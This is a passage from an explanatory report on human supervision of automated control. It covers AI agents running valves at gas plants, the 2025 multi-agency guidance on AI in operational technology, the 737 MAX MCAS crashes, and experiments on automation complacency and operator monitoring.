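The agent's signal can also stop. If the OPC link breaks, the valve may stay at the agent's last setting while conditions change. Engineers usually guard against this with a watchdog, a timer that returns control to the operator or an ordinary controller when the signal stops. For the 2022 run, Yokogawa and JSR said they had planned how to respond to AI malfunctions, but they did not publish the plan.

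Yokogawa (2026) has since announced that CENTUM R7.02, a new version of its control system, would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the AI now runs inside the controller that also runs the ordinary control loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens. Le Fil IA publishes AI-written articles without human review, so this detail deserves some caution. The new arrangement needs no link to a separate AI computer, and operators may find it more familiar. But a controller failure could disable the agent and the ordinary loops together, which makes a separate safety instrumented system more important.

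### The December 2025 guidance

Five weeks after the Fadhili announcement, agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

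Fadhili's agents act without approval, which conflicts with a strict reading of this advice. But the agencies use "human in the loop" loosely. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or readings from other sensors as points where a person can intervene. Baum and Laux would call most of these "human on the loop". An alarm that summons the operator when the amine level leaves its normal range could satisfy the looser reading.

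The strict reading would also defeat the purpose of these agents. At one adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes, an operator at Yokkaichi would have to approve 32 to 48 moves in an eight-hour shift, as many as the operators used to make by hand. Approval makes more sense for rare, important changes, such as a new version of the AI or a wider limit on its commands.

The agencies also want companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. They want operators to control when AI features are on. The staff at Yokkaichi say they can simply stop the AI and go back to normal operation. But for the two valves, normal operation meant moving them by hand, because conventional automation had never controlled them. Operators at Fadhili may also have to go back to manual control, since the agents took over areas that had needed it.

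A manual fallback depends on the operator's skill, and the agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. This would help an operator judge whether the agent is wrong, but it does not replace practice at controlling the column. Bainbridge made a more specific proposal, a short period of manual operation in every shift.

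The guidance is unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can produce plausible but false information. This warning does not apply to Fadhili, because FKDPP is not a language model and does not write explanations that could mislead an operator. But FKDPP can still choose the wrong valve position, and the agencies also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently.

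Most of the guidance's detailed examples concern predictive maintenance, in which AI recommends when to repair equipment. One such system has read-only access to plant data, so it cannot control the plant. The agencies offer sensible principles to companies that want to let an agent control valves, but no numerical limits on how far or how fast the agent may move them.

### What fewer manual interventions can mean

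Yokogawa presents the fall in manual interventions at Fadhili as a benefit, and it may well be one. Operators intervene less when a process is steadier, which leaves them more time for other work and fewer chances to make a mistake. But they also intervene less when they have stopped checking the process, and even if it is steadier, they get less practice at intervening.

Suppose a unit needs 100 interventions a month without the agent, and operators make 95 of them. With the agent, it needs 20, and they make 12. Interventions have fallen by 87%, but operators now make only 60% of those needed, down from 95%, and the number they miss has risen from five to eight. These numbers are invented, but an announcement that reports only the fall in interventions does not rule out a case like this.

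The remarks from Yokkaichi are just as ambiguous. Operators who once phoned to ask about stopping the AI now feel comfortable with it, and one staff member puts its reliability at 100%. Some of that trust is surely justified after years of good performance, but it can also make them complacent. The staff also say they learn new techniques by watching valve moves that no human would have thought of. This is a benefit, but the unfamiliarity of these moves also makes it harder to recognise a faulty one.

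The savings in amine circulation and steam could mean that the agents have removed waste, or that the unit has less spare capacity when the incoming gas suddenly contains more hydrogen sulphide, which would give operators less time to respond. Steadier control can make it safe to run closer to a limit, but the companies have not published the data needed to tell whether it did so here.

Aramco could find out by having engineers review the plant's records and count the times someone needed to intervene, whether or not anyone did. It could also switch off the agents on a simulator without warning and time how long the crew takes to regain control, much as the NRC requires for manual actions at nuclear plants. Repeating the test every year would show whether the crew's skills were fading.

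Agents that only advise leave more of the work with the operator. Yokogawa describes one type of AI that proposes target values for an operator to consider, and another that enters the targets itself while conventional control loops move the valves. In July 2026, Emerson added AI agents to Ovation, its control system for power and water plants. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes their purpose as helping operators resolve issues faster.

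Gopalakrishnan says that a couple of years ago AI vendors were mostly selling advice, which made customers more comfortable with the technology, and that the industry is now moving to agents that act. A wrong recommendation from an advisory agent has no effect unless an operator follows it. The operator also keeps some practice, but perhaps less than it seems, because typing in the AI's numbers all day, as the Yokkaichi operators did during the trial, doesn't necessarily give practice in choosing them.

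## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that acted again after pilots overrode it

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and all 346 people on board died. On both flights, a false sensor reading led a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots overrode it with a switch on the control wheel, but it could act again five seconds after they released the switch.

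MCAS followed fixed rules and used no AI. The case is still relevant because far more is public about how these crews used their override than about any intervention at Fadhili, and because engineers could easily build the same faults into an AI agent's override.

### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and farther forward. The US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) explained that these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow near a stall and in tight turns. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so a pilot pulling back on the column felt more resistance. MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the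 wing flaps up.

Pilots have two ways to raise or lower the nose. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. The trim moves the whole stabiliser, so the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot counteract it.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees per command, so a full command took about nine seconds. Repeated commands could move it more than 2.5 degrees in total, because MCAS did not account for the stabiliser's existing position. MCAS also relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft has two. When a pilot pressed and released the electric trim switch, MCAS reset, and it gave a new command if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later.

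That logic is defensible when the reading is true, since an aircraft that is still close to a stall may still need the help. With a reading stuck too high, the commands never end. Suppose each command takes away 2.5 degrees and the pilot puts back 2.0 every time, starting from a stabiliser setting of 4.6 (a unit on the trim scale is about one degree, and zero is the nose-down limit):

Setting after the nth command = 4.6 − 2.5n + 2.0(n − 1)

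The fifth command leaves the stabiliser at 0.1, and the sixth drives it to the limit, even though this pilot corrects 80% of every command. Real commands were smaller at high speed, so the number needed to reach the limit would differ in flight, but any shortfall in the corrections adds up in the same way.

### Lion Air: one aircraft, two crews

The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how two successive crews responded.

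The first crew's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and their speed and altitude displays disagreed. They countered several MCAS commands with the electric trim before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then set two switches to CUTOUT, which disconnected the motor that moves the stabiliser. The captain switched the motor back on, then off again when the problem returned almost immediately, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

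The captain told an engineer about some of the alerts. But the written defect entry was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault, according to a summary of the Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). The aircraft took off again as flight 610.

The new crew also countered the first commands with electric trim. Then they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. Nobody had told them that MCAS existed, so they had no reason to think the flaps had stopped the commands. They retracted the flaps, and MCAS gave more than 20 commands over the next six minutes. The crew countered all of them, but only partly corrected the last few.

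### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the cutout switches and the hand wheel

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a revised procedure for this failure. It told pilots to set the switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian 302 therefore had instructions that the Lion Air crews did not.

Shortly after take-off, the aircraft's left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the Ethiopian investigators' final report, gives the times from the flight recorders. Times in the table are in minutes and seconds, measured from the first MCAS command.

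| Time | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS commands nose down for 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 0:14 | The captain trims nose up for about 2 seconds | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS commands nose down for about 7 seconds | falls from 2.3 |
| 0:28 | The captain trims nose up for 9 seconds, ending the command early | back to 2.3 |
| 0:38 | The crew sets the switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 |
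| 0:43 | MCAS commands nose down, but the motor is disconnected | 2.3 |
| 1:49 | The first officer tries the hand wheel | 2.3 |
| 3:11 | With the motor reconnected, the crew trims nose up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 3:21 | MCAS commands nose down for about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recordings end | |

The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, suggested using the cutout switches. They stopped the third automatic command from taking effect, but also left the stabiliser stuck at half its original setting. The switches disconnect the pilots' own electric trim along with the automatic trim, so the crew could not use it to reverse the earlier automatic commands. Over the next two and a half minutes, they pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

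The pilots could now move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried it and reported within seconds that it was not working. By then the aircraft was flying faster than 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, with the engines still near take-off power. The false sensor reading had also stopped valid commands from reaching the automatic throttle, without any explicit alert.

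The investigators later tested the wheel on a rig, and a forum post, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, quotes their results. At 340 knots with the stabiliser correctly set, turning the wheel took 21 pounds of force, the motion was jerky, and 15 turns would have been tiring. With the stabiliser 1.5 units out of position at that speed, the testers could not turn the wheel with one hand. The Ethiopian stabiliser was 2.3 units below where it had been before MCAS acted. The comparison is rough because the correct setting changes with speed, but it makes the first officer's remark easy to believe.

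Reconnecting the motor went against the FAA's instructions and gave MCAS another chance to act, but it was the only other way to raise the stabiliser. Holding the trim switch for nine seconds, as the captain had done earlier, might have recovered almost two units of trim, and disconnecting the motor again within five seconds would have kept them. This was much harder to work out in the cockpit, with the stick shaker going and 94 pounds of force on the column, than it is in hindsight.

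### Whether the crew should have saved the aircraft

Flightradar24 reported that Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause. Their American and French counterparts, the NTSB and the BEA, took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB held that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. The BEA thought the report said too little about the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first acted.

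Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about what the pilots knew. AirInsight quotes the Ethiopian finding that Boeing supplied a crew operating manual and an aircraft flight manual that contained no information on MCAS. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had informed all operators about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week reports that regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

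The Indonesian report on Lion Air spread responsibility more widely. It listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Associated Press, 2019) summarises them as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

The NTSB is probably right that recovery was possible, since the first Lion Air crew managed it. The next crew to fly the same aircraft with the same fault crashed. After that crash, the FAA concluded from the first crew's success that an average crew with no prior awareness could handle the failure. But of the three crews known from these reports to have faced erroneous MCAS commands, only one landed. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are enough to reject a design that needs nearly every crew to succeed.

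### The response that certification assumed

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, and follow the procedures they had memorised. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column, for example by trimming. The guidance that NTSB quotes states that such forces do not last for "any significant duration", but does not give a number of seconds.

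On Ethiopian 302, the captain pulled on the column while the first command was still running but, by EAIB's times, did not trim until 14 seconds after the command began. The crew reached the cutout switches after 38 seconds, which is quick but not immediate.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. Those pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. The accident crews also had to deal with an active stick shaker and conflicting speed and altitude readings, because the bad sensor fed those systems too. The simulator runs therefore left out much of the diagnosis that the NRC's timing test includes.

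Based on these assumptions, Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS command as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how strict the safety requirements are, so Boeing's optimism about pilots led to less strict requirements for MCAS. Its assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly and didn't allow for even the one-in-ten failure rate that process plants assume for their operators.

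The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots. It recommended that manufacturers assess all the alerts a failure can produce, for every airliner certified in the US on similar assumptions about pilots. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking those assumptions, and displays that show pilots which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that the methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a later government review still found a lack of quantifiable data on human factors.

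### The redesign

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS remained, because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without it. Boeing made three main changes to it:

- **Two sensors.** The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences on the accident flights were about 20 and 59 degrees, so MCAS would not have acted on either.
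- **One activation per event.** MCAS can act again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold and risen again. Using the trim switch no longer resets it.
- **Limited authority.** MCAS stops moving the stabiliser while the elevator still has enough travel for the pilots to control the nose with the column alone.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them cannot show which is wrong, but this matters little here because MCAS is useful only in unusual manoeuvres and is safe to switch off in ordinary flight. If both sensors failed in the same way, the comparison would not detect it, and the pilots would depend on the other two changes.

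After the second change, MCAS can still act again after a pilot corrects it. It pauses if the pilot trims during an activation, and it may resume if the angle of attack is still high and rising. But its total movement in one event, before and after the pause, is limited to that of a single command, at most 2.5 degrees. The pilot may have to correct it twice but no longer has to keep correcting it for six minutes.

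The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The review found an extremely unlikely failure outside MCAS in which a flight control computer could move the stabiliser wrongly and the pilots would have had to react in time. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops such commands. Pilots also received new checklists and training.

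### What the crashes imply for other overrides

An override should persist, but on Lion Air 610 the crew's twentieth correction stopped MCAS for no longer than the first. An AI agent that recalculates a valve position every minute would cause the same problem if it treated the operator's change as one more disturbance to correct. Designers can prevent the agent from acting again until the operator hands control back or, as in the new MCAS, until conditions have really changed. A complete lockout is simpler, but operators may forget that the agent is off.

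The agent's total authority should also stay below the person's. Limiting each command is not enough. On Ethiopian 302, after two commands and two corrections, both pilots were needed to hold the nose up. Similarly, an agent limited to moving a valve by 5% at a time can open it by 50% in ten moves, unless engineers also limit the valve's final position.

Pilots and operators need to know that the agent exists and when it is acting. The Lion Air 610 crew disabled MCAS by extending the flaps and then, not knowing about it, enabled it again. The evidence for this rule is more mixed than for the others. An earlier Lion Air crew coped without having heard of MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew crashed even though their airline had received instructions. A bulletin about an agent does not show a crew, in the middle of an emergency, that the agent is moving the controls.

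A manual fallback must be physically usable in the conditions where people will need it. The crew of Ethiopian 302 could not turn the trim wheel by hand, and the cutout switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with the automation's. Separate switches would have let the crew stop MCAS and keep their own electric trim. During the redesign, the FAA had Boeing analyse and test the wheel forces, and accepted them up to the maximum operating speed. Ethiopian 302 was flying faster than that, so a crew in the same position today might still be unable to turn the wheel. The redesign protects crews mainly by making MCAS much less likely to put them in that position.

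## Laboratory experiments on automation complacency since 1993

People who supervise reliable automation may get no warning when it misses a fault, unlike the pilots of the two crashed 737 MAX aircraft, who had a shaking control column to alert them. The screen can look much as it does when nothing is wrong, so supervisors find the fault only if they look for it. Since 1993 psychologists have measured how often people do, mostly with students, simulators and simple automation rather than AI agents.

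### The 1993 experiments

Accident investigators blamed complacency for crashes long before anyone produced it in a laboratory. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1989 attempt to induce it, in which participants directed simulated air traffic for two hours with a collision-warning aid that failed twice. They responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. The psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suspected that the session had been too short and that the participants had too little else to do.

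In two experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. To keep participants busy, the main experiment gave them two manual tasks, tracking and managing the aircraft's fuel. An automated routine monitored the engines and dealt with malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that it missed.

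The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it handled. According to Prinzel, reliability stayed at 87.5% for one group and 56.25% for another, and switched between the two every ten minutes for a third. Out of 16 malfunctions, the person would have to find two at the higher reliability and seven at the lower.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collected later papers by Parasuraman's group for the US Navy. In one of them, participants caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines by hand, but only about 32% of those that the automation missed.

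Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an impression of a device when they first meet it and do not reconsider as long as it behaves the same way. Automation whose performance keeps changing gives them a reason to reconsider. The groups were so small, though, that the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect of the reliability level.

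In the second experiment, monitoring the engines was the only task, and people detected the failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see the malfunctions, so having other work to do had hurt detection in the main experiment. This matters for staffing because companies often justify automation by the other duties the operator can now take on. The result does not show that an operator with nothing else to do would stay alert all night, because the sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could keep watching a display on which little happens.

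Experienced pilots did better than novices but showed the same pattern. In a comparison from Parasuraman's group, eight pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions when working manually and about 55% when using automation. Prinzel reports that moving the engine display to the centre of the screen did not help either in a 1997 replication. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, but constant high reliability still made them more complacent.

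Airlines and plants also care about how many malfunctions both the automation and the person miss. Suppose the person's 32% detection rate stayed the same regardless of the automation's reliability. The more reliable routine would handle 87.5% of malfunctions and the person would catch 32% of the remaining 12.5%, for a total of 91.5%. That is more than the 75% that people caught by hand, so automation can make the system safer while making the person a poor backup. With the less reliable routine, the total would be about 70%, which is less than people caught by hand.

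The earlier example of a gas plant operator assumed a 90% chance of noticing that something was wrong. If that chance were 32% and nothing else changed, the operator would stop 22% of faults instead of 62%. The 32% figure is consistent with the 90% success rate that process plants often assume for operators, because that rate is for responding to an alarm. But the lower figure suggests that a safety analysis should give very little credit to an operator who has to notice a fault without an alarm.

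### Showing people that the aid can fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether training could prevent complacency in a setting closer to an industrial plant. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which controls the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. Valves leaked or became blocked, and sensors failed. An automated aid raised an alarm for each fault, named the cause and listed the steps for fixing it, which the student then carried out.

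The students could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the previous four minutes. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers could record what each student had looked at. Meanwhile, the students had to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

In a four-hour first session, all participants learned to find faults without the aid. In the next session, they were all told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During the practice that followed, the aid missed two out of ten faults for half of the participants, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The aid worked perfectly for the other half.

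The real test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, did not respond to the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Students who had only the warning | Students who had also seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
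| Ordered the wrong repair after the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The warning alone was almost no help at the first missed fault. By the second, the students who had only been warned did nearly as well as the others, so they seem to have learned from a single failure during the task what the training would have taught them. Learning this way may be too dangerous in a plant, because the first failure may release the gas.

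Seeing the aid miss faults did not make students more suspicious of its diagnoses. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the specific function that failed rather than the whole machine. A training course would therefore have to demonstrate each kind of failure separately, and its designers can include only the kinds they have thought of.

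About 17 of the 23 students whose results counted ordered the wrong repair. Most of those 17 had not checked every relevant reading, but about a fifth, three or four people, had looked at everything they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed it. Telling those three or four to check more would not have helped, because they needed to believe what they had seen or have time to think about it.

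These groups are tiny, and a few students behaving differently would change the percentages a lot, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact 18%. The difference at the first missed fault is still large enough to take seriously.

### More automation, and worse recovery

An aid that only identifies a fault leaves the repair to a person, while the agents at Fadhili move the valves themselves. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to study how such differences affect people. They ranked systems by "degree of automation", which rises when automation takes over a later stage of the work or does more of the work within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

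As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. When the automation failed, however, people performed worse and had less situation awareness. These problems were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

The boundary between analysis and recommendation makes sense because operators have to think about the process to choose a response from an analysis, but can follow a recommended action without understanding the process. Nobody notices this difference until the recommendation is wrong.

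Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the trade-off holds in real control rooms, because they doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they find. Their objection is a fair reason not to apply the meta-analysis's numerical estimates to a refinery, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the effect, since operators in a complex plant also need to understand the process before they can take over.

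### Missing what is rare

Another explanation for missed failures is that they are rare. People who search for something miss a larger share of targets when there are few of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Baggage screeners and radiologists have the same problem, because most bags contain no weapon and most scans show no tumour.

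Part of the reason is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and this can be quite sensible. Suppose an operator sees a pressure reading that is 50 times as likely when the agent has made a mistake as when it hasn't. If the agent makes a mistake in one case out of ten, Bayes' rule gives:

Odds of a mistake = (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 50 ≈ 5.6 to 1

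The operator should be about 85% sure that the agent is wrong. If the agent makes a mistake in one case out of a thousand, the same reading gives:

Odds of a mistake = (0.001 ÷ 0.999) × 50 ≈ 0.05 to 1

The chance that the agent is at fault is now about 5%, and a broken gauge or an unusual manoeuvre is a more likely explanation. So the more reliable an agent becomes, the harder it is to be sure that it is at fault when it does go wrong. An operator who waits for certainty will usually be right to wait, but will act too late when the agent has actually failed. Where delay could be catastrophic, even a 5% chance may justify stopping the agent.

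The 1993 results depended more on competing tasks and the automation's constant reliability than on how rare failures were. People with the less reliable automation had three and a half times as many failures to find as people with the more reliable automation, but they did not detect a significantly larger share. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures well at every level of reliability. Rarity probably matters much more in a plant, where an agent may run for months without a serious mistake.

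### When looking less often is sensible

The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. An operator with many things to watch should look most often at the ones that are likely to go wrong. Rarely checking a reliable system can be the best use of limited attention, even though the operator will sometimes miss a fault. A missed fault alone therefore does not prove that the operator was complacent.

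A small calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose an operator checks an agent every T hours and each check costs c, counting the other work it interrupts. Faults that nobody would otherwise notice begin at a rate of r per hour, and each one costs L per hour until the operator finds it. A fault begins at a random moment between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 hours:

Cost per hour = c/T + r × L × T/2

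Frequent checks make the first term large and infrequent ones make the second term large. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2c ÷ (r × L))

If a check costs $1, a fault begins once in 1,000 hours, and an undetected fault wastes $2,000 of product an hour, the best interval between checks is one hour. Checks and faults together then cost $2 an hour. Checking every six minutes would cost about $10 an hour, nearly all of it spent checking an agent that is working properly.

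If some faults show on the screen for only 15 minutes, an operator who follows the best schedule exactly and checks once an hour will miss three quarters of them. An experimenter who counted only the misses would call this operator complacent.

Because of the square root, an agent a hundred times as reliable needs a tenth as many checks, or one every ten hours in this example. Higher stakes call for more checks. If the fault released toxic gas and cost $20 million an hour, the operator should check the less reliable agent every 36 seconds and the more reliable one every six minutes. Nobody can do that for a whole shift along with other work, so the sensible response is an alarm or an automatic trip.

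The calculation also assumes that the operator knows how often the agent fails. After 1,000 hours without a fault, the true rate could still be three per 1,000 hours, since an agent with that rate would run that long without a fault about 5% of the time. Operators who relax in proportion to the record may easily relax too much. They may also weigh interruption against damage differently from everyone else, because the interruption falls on them and most of the damage falls on their employer and the neighbours.

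*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to data from earlier experiments on the flight simulation. In its model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. This differs from the gas plant example and shows how much the best strategy depends on the costs a modeller chooses. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

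In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey answered the objection by defining complacency mainly in terms of attention. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to show that the person checked less than some standard requires, and that performance suffered as a result. The life-support experiments come close to meeting this definition. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings that would verify it and counted how many of them each student opened. Over the nine earlier faults, students who fell for the false diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for students who caught it.

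This is much better evidence than a count of misses, but it does not settle the argument. The researchers' standard was complete verification, and a student with two other tasks and an aid that had always been right could reasonably check less. But rational sampling cannot explain the students who opened every relevant reading and still followed the aid. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention, and a person can look at a reading without taking in what it means.

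The dispute matters to a plant mostly when managers decide whom to blame. If the operator followed a sensible checking schedule and still missed the fault, disciplining the operator won't prevent the next miss. Managers have to make checking easier, keep faults visible for longer, or stop relying on someone to notice them.

### What reduces complacency

Temporarily returning the task to the person is one of the best-supported ways to reduce complacency. In one experiment, later published by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), 18 non-pilots used the flight simulation for 90 minutes. During the first 40 minutes, they detected about 35% of the automated engine monitor's failures. Some of them then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, this group detected about 62% of failures, while the others' detection rate stayed low. Experienced pilots also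 benefited from the manual period.

The improvement faded as the automation ran on, but a second ten-minute period of manual work, half an hour after the first, restored it. Having everyone take over at a fixed time worked about as well as having only those whose detection rate had fallen below 57% do so, so a plant could use a simple timetable. These results support Bainbridge's proposal of a short manual period in every shift, but suggest that one per shift may be too few to keep people checking, even if it is enough to preserve their skills.

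In another experiment that Morrison collected, control of the tracking task switched between the person and the automation three to ten times in 20 minutes. Early results showed that people performed worse with more switches, but less so when they controlled the switching themselves. In a plant, the process also matters, since a chemical unit may take more than ten minutes to settle after someone takes over.

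Varying the automation's reliability reduced complacency in 1993, but a company is very unlikely to run a less reliable system half the time. The variable automation handled about 72% of malfunctions on average, so people would have had to catch about 70% of the rest to match the 91.5% total calculated for constant high reliability. In a plant, each extra automation failure is also a hazard. Simulated failures are a better way to get the same effect.

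Training that includes failures does this with few resources, but only for the kinds of failure that people have experienced. The life-support experiment does not show how long the effect lasts, because participants were trained and tested on the same day.

Ordinary practice without failures does much less. The 2010 review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The success with missed faults shows that this conclusion does not hold for every kind of training, though the false diagnosis fits it well.

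In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But it matters what people are accountable for. Sterz and colleagues' overseer, who has to file a report after each override, is accountable only for intervening. A plant that asks operators to explain why they stopped the agent should also ask for an explanation when they let a bad action through.

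The 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second person may not prevent it. This agrees with the Process Safety Leadership Group's doubts about checks by a colleague.

Prinzel found that people who were confident in their monitoring skills were less prone to complacency, but they also made less use of the automation to manage their workload and fell into other hazardous states of awareness, such as daydreaming and tunnel vision. Hiring confident operators would therefore reduce complacency but increase these other problems.

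Regular manual work and practice with failures have the strongest support of these measures, and a plant can combine them on a simulator. Neither restored perfect detection. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary drawing on psychology and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible even in principle. Whether or not that is true, none of these experiments supports designing a plant that depends on perfect vigilance.

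### Students, short sessions and real work

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than any system a company would use to control toxic gas. The most reliable routine in 1993 missed one malfunction in eight, and the life-support aid failed three times in 100 minutes. If complacency grows as failures become rarer, professional operators may be worse at catching them than the students were. Operators also have years to form habits, compared with a few hours for the students.

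Other differences, however, suggest that real operators would detect more failures. They know the process, work with colleagues and can be hurt if it goes wrong, whereas a student who misses a simulated oxygen leak still receives the €40. The eight pilots detected more failures than the novices, which suggests that experience helps, but they were using a simplified simulation. These experiments don't establish whether the detection rate in a real control room would be higher or lower than 32%.

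Two hours is also too short to measure the loss of manual skill. In the studies that Morrison collected, people who got a task back after ten minutes of automation did it at least as well as before. Those results don't show how well an operator would do who last ran the column by hand a year ago. No one in the simulator faced a manager who wanted to keep production going, as plant operators may.

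In a more recent review, Vu and colleagues question how much of the research on automation applies to offices, because it has concentrated on tasks that require perception and movement, often in emergencies. They also found evidence that when automation greatly exceeds people's abilities, people may feel that they contribute too little and intervene more often than they should. Vasta and Biondi (2025) undertook a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because studies of partly automated cars disagreed about drivers' workload. Some found that it fell unhelpfully low, while others found it about the same as in manual driving.

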